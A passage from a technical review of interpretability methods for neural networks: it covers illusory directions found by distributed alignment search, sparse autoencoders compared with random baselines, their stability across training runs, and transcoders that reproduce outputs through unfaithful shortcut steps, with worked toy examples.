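| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (5, 0) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0) | 1 |
| The diagonal direction | (3, 2) | 5 |

Patching along the diagonal direction works by using the variation in h₁ to push h₂ to 2, a value h₂ never has in normal operation. A researcher who tried only this direction might wrongly conclude that it stores x for later use.

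Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the IOI circuit, the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers mainly indicates which name came first. They used DAS to find a direction carrying this information in an MLP between the two groups of heads, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little. For comparison, they found another direction in the residual stream, which does carry the signal. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

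| Part patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole set of activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting does not explain this. Testing on new names, which exposed the non-linear maps, does not expose this illusion.

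MLPs can have many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 hidden activations but a 768-dimensional output, so at least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues expect similar illusions in most MLPs that sit between two communicating components. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction that changed the answer, and its effect was stronger.

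They also found directions in GPT-2 XL where patching changed which facts the model gave, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In many layers, these patches closely resembled an established method that edits facts with a small change to an MLP's weights. This helps explain why such edits can succeed in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may include a disconnected part.

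To show this, they tested h₃ in the toy network by removing its disconnected part. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the inputs above, patching along h₃ gives 5, but they calculate that patching along the remainder gives only 1.8. The test would therefore reject the direction that carries the signal.

That calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but here it removes the discrepancy. Their broader criticism of the test still applies, because the rescaled test also gives 5 for the diagonal direction. The toy network has only one output, so every direction that affects that output has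 the same remainder after rescaling, and the test cannot distinguish the real pathway from the illusory one.

Both groups also recognise that the toy network has more than one reasonable description. Wu and colleagues compare it to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the three hidden activations can give the diagonal direction the role of h₃. They argue that such a rotation would be much less natural in GPT-2 because it would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream.

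The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues count as finding nothing. They note that reducing the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would halve its lead without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues respond that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so three components with an effect this large could reliably change the answer. Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to the experiment on facts, where each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts.

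The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Wu and colleagues largely reproduced the GPT-2 results, with accuracies of 4% for the MLP direction and 70% for the residual stream. Both groups think DAS can find real structure, and Geiger is also listed as an author on the 2024 conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. The groups still disagree about whether a direction belongs to the model's mechanism simply because changing it has the predicted effect.

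Méloux and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the purpose of the explanation. A direction that reliably changes the model's answer is useful for control, whatever pathway it uses. Makelov and colleagues have the stronger case when the claim is about how the model normally works. They concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel each other out, which would also explain why patching the whole layer has little effect. But the search also finds a direction that changes the model's answer when the MLP has random weights and so has learned no such signals.

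### Empty claims or missing constraints

Claims about a network's mechanism are essentially empty when the maps are unrestricted. If every algorithm that solves the task can pass the test, passing is no evidence for any particular one.

This conclusion does not hold for every restricted test. In the small network, the copies explanation failed when the units were fixed in advance, and it would still fail with any rotation. A claim that a model runs an algorithm is therefore meaningful only if researchers specify which maps are allowed, and they need a reason for that choice other than a high score.

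Repeating the search with random weights is a useful control, as it was for saliency maps. Both the eight-layer map and the MLP direction can be found with random weights, so finding them is not evidence of a learned mechanism. The linear map's improvement during training is better evidence, though it does not prove that the model uses the variable.

The results from Méloux and colleagues are harder to address. They mapped algorithms to groups of neurons, and two different algorithms still matched the same trained network. A control with random weights cannot distinguish between the two. Méloux and colleagues propose accounting for everything an explanation leaves out, which could help. Another possible constraint is to require the parts of an explanation to sum to the model's weights. These results are a better reason to look for further constraints than to give up on mechanisms, but more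 than one explanation may still remain.

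## Sparse dictionaries compared with random ones

Circuits and causal abstractions start from parts that a researcher has chosen, such as attention heads or the variables of an algorithm. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its parts, which are directions, from the model's activations.

Researchers look for directions rather than single neurons partly because of the superposition hypothesis, set out in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread series of papers. A network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If only a few features are active at once, it should be possible to work out which ones produced a given activation vector.

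### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each latent, or dictionary entry:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

The function f sets most of these strengths to zero. The decoder then adds up the active latents' directions, which are the columns of W_dec, in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts both layers to minimise the average over many activations of

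‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second, the L1 penalty, encourages sparsity, and λ sets its weight. Some newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps only the k largest strengths on each token, and BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

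Neither term in the loss depends on what the model does with its activations. An SAE can therefore learn any directions that summarise the data compactly, whether or not later layers use them.

### How one feature becomes several

Suppose a model uses one coordinate to mark colour words and another to mark how warm the colour is, and later layers read the two separately. "Red" produces the activation (1, 0.5) and "blue" produces (1, −0.5). Here are three possible dictionaries, with directions of length 1 and strengths that cannot be negative. The numbers given for each dictionary are the same for both words.

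| Latents | Active latents | Squared error | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour word | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Colour word, warm, cool | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Red, blue | 1 | 0 | 1.12 |

The second dictionary matches the model's coordinates, but the third is just as accurate with fewer active latents and a smaller penalty, so training favours it. The third dictionary has no latent for colour words in general, although the model has a coordinate for them. With enough latents, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every shade.

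*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a large SAE can replace one latent from a smaller SAE. It also describes a related problem, feature absorption. If a dictionary has one latent for words starting with L and another for "lion", the general latent may not activate on "lion". Its label then describes a rule that the latent does not follow.

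### Recovering known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents.

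They measured accuracy by explained variance:

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity to some latent was above 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that the data contained enough information to find them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found three.

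In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 7–9% of features account for roughly 50–60% of all feature activations, so a dictionary can explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare features.

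The features in these tests occurred independently, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best.

### Partly random dictionaries

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that were partly random:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay random. The encoder learns when to use them.
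- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, which largely fixes the contexts that activate each latent. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They trained each version on 500 million tokens, mostly using activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for activation vectors with 2,304 entries. Besides reconstruction, the researchers ran three tests:

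- **Interpretability.** A language model describes a latent after reading passages that activate it. A second model uses the description to predict which of 100 other passages activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5.
- **Sparse probing.** The researchers pick the latent that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and measure how accurately it identifies the concept.
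- **Causal editing.** They transfer selected latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the others.

The best partly random version scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures use whichever version did best on each test. The results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents show how much the versions differed:

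| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single version nearly matched the trained SAE on everything.

### What a near tie means

A dictionary with random directions can score 0.69 on sparse probing, so a trained dictionary's score of 0.72 is weak evidence that training found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

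The results do not show that random latents are as good as trained ones, partly because the baselines also learn a great deal. Interpretability and sparse probing depend on when latents activate, which the encoder determines, and two of the three baselines have a fully trained encoder. The baseline with a frozen encoder is the stricter control for these tests, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

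The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to it, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in this space. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, but even then a latent can reach a similarity of 0.31 with a useful perpendicular direction.

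Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

Where the gaps were not significant, the tests may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference. Chanin scored one SAE five times in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and found that scores from two single runs of this sparse probing test must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably told apart. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging three training runs, but their gap of 0.03 for the frozen decoder was still not significant. On artificial data, Chanin found that almost every trained SAE scored above 99% accuracy on a 16-latent version of the test, for individual features the dictionary was large enough to include, even though the average similarity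 between the SAEs' directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Causal editing has a different weakness. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it leaves the target fact unchanged but preserves the others. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and was at chance on sparse probing, but it scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained SAE. This near tie is weak evidence about either dictionary, though the scores above 0.7 in Gemma's middle layer are harder to dismiss.

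### Dictionaries for untrained models

Another control trains the SAE normally but randomises the model, as earlier tests of saliency maps had done. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its state before training and with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of a similar size. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

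A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the descriptions were then scored on whether they could be used to identify the tokens that activated the latents. In the larger models, trained and randomised versions scored similarly. The control with inconsistent token vectors scored close to chance.

One reason may be that a random network preserves much of the structure in its input. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, which has different directions but the same sparse strengths z. A particular word can therefore still produce a recognisable activation in a random transformer. The researchers also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they did not settle which effect matters more.

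This result does not refute SAEs. A latent that activates on "cat" may correctly describe a random network in which "cat" has a distinctive activation, so a convincing description can be accurate without being evidence of anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility, and say they do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. They also found a difference that the interpretability score did not reflect. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas in the randomised models they mostly continued to respond to one or a few.

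### What the reconstruction error hides

An SAE reconstructs an activation x only approximately, as x̂, which leaves an error e = x − x̂. Researchers who insert an SAE into a model sometimes add this error back so that the rest of the model runs normally. But x̂ + e = x for every dictionary, including a random one, so the model's outputs will match the originals exactly however good or bad the dictionary is.

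The error can also contain the part of the activation that later layers use. Suppose an activation is (10, 1) and the dictionary has only the direction (1, 0). The error is (0, 1), about 1% of the activation's squared length. If the next layer uses only the second coordinate, the error contains everything it uses. In the artificial data above, the missing features were mostly rare, which could be a serious gap for someone looking for rare but dangerous behaviour.

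Researchers get a more informative test by inserting the reconstruction x̂ without the error and comparing the rise in the model's loss with the rise after zero ablation. But zero ablation can raise the loss so much that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. If zero ablation raises the loss by 10 and the reconstruction raises it by 0.5, the score is 95%, but an increase of 0.5 may still be large for a language model.

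### Training on the model's output

In 2024, Dan Braun and others proposed end-to-end training, which inserts the SAE's reconstruction into the model and penalises the difference between the model's original and new outputs. In the example above, this penalty would push the SAE to learn the second coordinate despite its small size.

This discourages latents that have no effect on the output, but it does not force the reconstruction to follow the model's own steps. In the ablation example near the start, the next step outputs 2 whether a part's activation is 4 or 8, so an SAE trained only on outputs could replace every 4 with an 8 without increasing its loss. Requiring later activations to match as well would penalize changes that affect them, but this change does not. The method can still reward splitting, because "red" and "blue" latents that reconstruct the activation exactly leave the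 output unchanged.

### Random baselines as a routine control

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three partly random versions with the same data and settings as any new SAE, and comparing them with the SAE on every test used to support it. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so the control is practical at this scale. Some applied work already includes a simpler control. For example, *SAE-Audit* (2026), a paper on predicting clinical trial results, compares SAE latents with an equal number of random directions.

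If a sparse dictionary clearly outscored these baselines, that would show that training contributed to its score. Its latents still might not be the model's own parts, because training also produces the split "red" and "blue" latents.

### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds features that are really in the model, retraining it from different random weights should find them again. Paulo and Belrose tested this by pairing the latents of separately trained SAEs and counting a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Smaller dictionaries agreed more. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% agreement for an SAE with 15 latents.

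Some unshared latents had good descriptions, so a readable latent can still depend on the random initialization. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

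Together, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided it differently. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 features lay in a single plane. The SAEs all found the plane but learned different directions within it. In such cases, the region may be a real part of the model even though the individual latents are arbitrary.

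SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had far fewer stable latents, although the descriptions of their latents could still score well. Agreement between runs therefore revealed a failure that the interpretability score did not.

Agreement between runs is informative only if the runs start from different weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of training, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most of its directions had barely moved. Two SAEs could therefore look alike just because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed, and they suspect this explains another team's success in matching latents between layers.

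Matching directions can also mislead when researchers compare separate models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that 98% of decoder directions matched between SAEs for separately trained models, using a looser threshold of 0.5. Yet an SAE from one model reconstructed the other's activations worse than a constant guess until McCann rotated the activations. If the two activation spaces differ by a random rotation, there is no obvious reason for learned directions to match, so the match may come from something else the SAEs shared, such as their starting weights.

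Another check is to change the type of SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares two types on the same tokens in Gemma-2-2B by counting the layers in which each token's latent was necessary. The two counts differed by at most two layers for 93% of code and maths tokens, but for only 29% of function words, such as "the" and "of".

Even perfect agreement between runs would not rule out structure that comes from the loss rather than the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were much more stable than TopK SAEs, with 81% of latents reappearing in almost every run, but explained less of the variance. In the colour example, every successful run would find "red" and "blue", because that dictionary has the lowest loss, and no run would find the model's coordinate for colour words.

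## Transcoders that compute the right output by the wrong steps

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activations at one point in a model. Explaining how an MLP transforms those activations is harder, because each latent affects many neurons and each neuron responds nonlinearly. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) bypasses the neurons with a transcoder, which has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE but learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. A latent's encoder determines which inputs activate it, and its decoder determines what it adds to the output, so researchers can calculate how strongly one latent drives another without analyzing the original neurons.

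### From transcoders to attribution graphs

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) imitates a single MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs built on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which imitates all of a model's MLPs together. Each CLT latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, using a separate decoder for each. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, the latents' activations and the predicted MLP output are

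zˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_decᵏ→ˡ zᵏ, summed over all layers k up to l.

Training minimises the squared error at every layer plus a sparsity penalty:

Σ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · zᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the vector made by joining all of latent i's decoders end to end, and c is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second sum roughly counts the active latents.

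The cross-layer design shortens explanations when a model strengthens the same signal over several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a seven-step chain made entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaced this chain with latents in layer 1.

A replacement model is the original model with every MLP output swapped for the transcoder's prediction. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model to study a particular prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but adding the error back guarantees this for any transcoder, as it does for any SAE.

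An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the likely output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for the parts added back. The strength of an edge is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w is the combined weight of all the linear routes from the source to the target. If a latent has incoming edges of 3, 1 and −1.5, they add up to 2.5, which is its input before the activation function. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to latents that promote sports in general, and another runs from "Michael Jordan" to latents that promote basketball.

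### Describing contents and describing steps

Olah distinguishes between modelling a network's representation, which an SAE does, and modelling its computation. If an SAE's latents are understandable and add up to the right activations, they validly describe what those activations contain, even if they make the next computation hard to follow. On this view, a dictionary that splits colour into "red" and "blue" is inconvenient but not false.

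Explaining a layer with a transcoder involves a stronger claim than explaining it with an SAE, because the transcoder replaces the layer's computation. A transcoder can have clear latents and a low error on ordinary text but compute the output differently from the layer, so it may respond differently to unusual inputs. Olah writes that he underestimated how big a change it was when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders in 2024.

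### The absolute-value example

Olah's toy network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. On random inputs, most of which contain many zeros, a transcoder recovers these neurons almost exactly.

Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur throughout the training data. A new latent appeared, of the form

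p · ReLU(λ p·x − b),

where λ is now just a scaling factor. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, this latent has an activation of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 whenever that is positive. It is 1 on p and 0 on (1, 1, 0, …). On p it writes the whole answer, (1, 1, 1, 0, …), by itself. The latents for the first three inputs still exist, but their encoders have shifted so that they stay silent on p. The network has no neuron that detects p, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network calculates.

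Changing the input slightly reveals the difference. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.5, the network's first three outputs become (0.5, 1, 1). The memorising latent's activation falls to 0.5, and if the other latents stay inactive, the transcoder's become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

A transcoder memorises p only if p is repeated in the data and the loss includes a sparsity penalty. Using one latent instead of three reduces the number of active latents by two each time p occurs. If p makes up 5% of the data, the average reduction is 0.1 active latents per input, which the loss multiplies by the weight of the penalty. Memorising p therefore barely lowers the loss if p is rare, and doesn't lower it at all without the penalty. Olah varied the repetition and the penalty weight, and found that their product determined whether memorising latents formed.

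A latent like this would be correct if the network had also memorised p, and language models probably do memorise some text. Finding one in a transcoder for a real model therefore does not prove an error.

### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy compares how the two respond to small changes. A layer's Jacobian is a table of gradients, in which the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. Here are the parts for the first three inputs, at p:

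| | Network | Memorising latent |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the network, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each depends on all three.

The Jacobian is a good summary of a one-layer mechanism because it does not depend on irrelevant differences in the weights. It is the sum, over the active ReLU neurons, of each neuron's output weights multiplied by its input weights. Reordering the neurons leaves this sum unchanged, and so does doubling a neuron's input weights while halving its output weights.

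Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the transcoder's loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²_F,

the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. In the table, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6.

Calculating every entry for a real MLP on every input would be extremely expensive, but random vectors give an estimate. Let D be the difference between the Jacobians, and let v be a random vector whose entries are independently 1 or −1. Then

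E‖Dv‖² = E[vᵀDᵀDv] = tr(DᵀD · E[vvᵀ]) = tr(DᵀD) = ‖D‖²_F.

The third step works because E[vvᵀ] is the identity matrix. Each entry of v squares to 1, and the product of two different entries averages 0. In the example, Dv = (v₂ + v₃, v₁ + v₃, v₁ + v₂). Its squared length is 12 for the two choices of v whose signs all agree and 4 for the other six, so the average is 6, as it should be. Training needs only one or a few random vectors per input, and automatic differentiation can calculate their effects with little compute.

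In the toy example, the penalty removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted.

A transcoder can also satisfy the penalty unhelpfully, by using latents with small activations but large gradients. For example, the latent ReLU(10x − 9.99) has an activation of only 0.01 at x = 1, but its gradient there is 10. Such latents can correct the Jacobian while adding little to the output or to a penalty based on activation size. Olah found that the tanh penalty made this much less of a problem, because it comes closer to counting active latents. He also suggests penalising each latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

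Even a faithful transcoder should probably not match the Jacobian exactly. Under superposition, one feature may be spread over ten neurons that also represent other features. Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong component for the active feature and nine weak ones for the others. A transcoder that copied the weak components would reproduce interference that plays no useful part in the computation.

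### Jacobians of transcoders for language models

Sparsity also limits how well a transcoder can match an MLP. Each active latent responds to one direction and writes along one direction, so it contributes a matrix of rank one. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, points out that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian therefore cannot exceed its L0, the number of active latents. In contrast, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes a ReLU MLP as dividing its input space into regions and applying a relatively high-rank linear function in each.

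Lindsey and colleagues compared transcoders' Jacobians with those of an 18-layer language model and found that the match appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew. They propose replacing latents with larger pieces that each apply a whole linear transformation when active. At the same L0, these pieces matched the model's Jacobian substantially better. They suspect that ordinary transcoders break calculations into too many special cases. When a model adds numbers, for example, the latents stand for individual entries in an addition table, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", but other work suggests that models represent numbers geometrically and can add them with simpler transformations.

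Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they approximate in Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. In one later layer, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Nearly all of this similarity came from latents whose encoder and decoder both closely matched a single neuron. The remaining latents alone had a similarity of about 0.05.

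A score of 0.3 is hard to judge, because nobody knows how much of the Jacobian is interference that a good transcoder should leave out. But Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from the MLP's own most active neurons, followed by a trained linear correction. This replacement matched the original model's predictions more closely than a transcoder-based one did, even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn must therefore reduce reconstruction error without helping to reproduce the model's behaviour.

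The transcoders were better than neurons at detecting specific phrases such as "social security". When the researchers chose the best latent for detecting each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase 75.6% of the time. For neurons, this almost never happened. In a model with known features, *Sparse Transformer* found that a transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for an SAE. Training a transcoder to predict a layer's output can therefore help to identify the layer's parts, even if it doesn't guarantee that the transcoder computes the output by the right steps.

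### A two-step calculation reduced to one

Memorising a recurrent input can happen in any transcoder. CLTs can also leave out whole steps, because a latent in an early layer can write the result of a later calculation directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates this with a small network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that the two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand. Layer 0 has four neurons:

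- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1. If the values are the other way round, f = 1, and if they are equal, both neurons are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. Layer 1 has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It is 1 only when both pairs differ.

| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
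| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, 1, 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. Both reconstructed the network's values perfectly. Like the neuron it replaced, the PLT for layer 1 read only e, f, g and h, and was active only when the answer was true. It did not use a, b, c and d, although they were still available in the residual stream.

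With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT used no latents in layer 1 and computed everything with eight layer-0 latents, which together formed a lookup table. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final one. The other four detected that a pair was equal and cancelled unwanted contributions.

A simplified latent shows how one step can replace two:

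ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

This transcoder feature is 1 on the input (1, −1, −1, 1) and 0 on the other 15 inputs. It can write 1 to e and h through its layer-0 decoder and 1 to i through its layer-1 decoder. In the resulting circuit, e and h have no effect on i.

Ablation shows that this is wrong. Setting e to 0 before layer 1 reads it lowers the network's sum to 1, and i becomes 0. The CLT predicts no change, because the lookup latent has already written 1 to i.

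### Why extra decoders are almost free

In the sparsity penalty, an active latent pays for the length of its joined decoders. Suppose one latent writes e and h with unit strength. Its decoder has a length of √2, or about 1.41. Adding i raises the length to √3, about 1.73. A separate layer-1 latent for i would have a length of 1. With c and the activation both equal to 1, the costs are:

| How the transcoder produces i | Cost of e and h | Extra cost of i | Total |
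|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latent in layer 1 | tanh(1.41) = 0.89 | tanh(1) = 0.76 | 1.65 |
| Extra decoder on the layer-0 latent | 0.89 | tanh(1.73) − tanh(1.41) = 0.05 | 0.94 |

The shortcut produces i with about a fifteenth of the penalty. More generally, one latent that writes with equal strength to N layers has a decoder length of √N, whereas N separate latents have a total length of N. The tanh function then flattens the remaining difference. A TopK transcoder has no such penalty on the extra decoders.

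Transcoders should be less likely to learn shortcuts when a lookup table would need a huge number of latents. The researchers acknowledge that four binary inputs are a very easy case.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If CLTs move later computation into early layers, unusually many latents should be active in those layers. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. The PLTs, which were also trained jointly, had similar numbers of active latents across layers.

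In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B built with per-layer transcoders, each layer contributed a similar amount to the predicted token, but in graphs built with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1. This comparison is less controlled, because different groups trained the two kinds of transcoder.

Neither pattern proves that the CLTs skipped steps. CLTs are meant to replace chains of latents, such as the seven Copenhagen ones, with early latents, and this would also shift activity towards the first layers. The researchers distinguish this from skipping steps by asking whether a later layer turns the signal into something new or only strengthens it. Cutting the connection between the layers should destroy the behaviour only if the later layer produces something new. They ran this test in the toy network but not in the language models.

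In preliminary work on cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents that wrote more to later layers were less likely to match any neuron in the layer they read from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This could be a sign of invented structure, but a latent that correctly combined several layers might not match any single neuron either.

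The two kinds of transcoder differ most clearly on the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The PLT graph has one group of latents that promotes forms of "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs in lists. The second group activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists, and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing it made the model predict "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

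The CLT graph has no verb group. Its "sell" latents connect mainly to latents in the first two layers, most of which encode individual tokens or are active almost everywhere. A researcher would conclude from the PLT graph that the model combines general grammar with some memorised text, but from the CLT graph that it only looks up the text.

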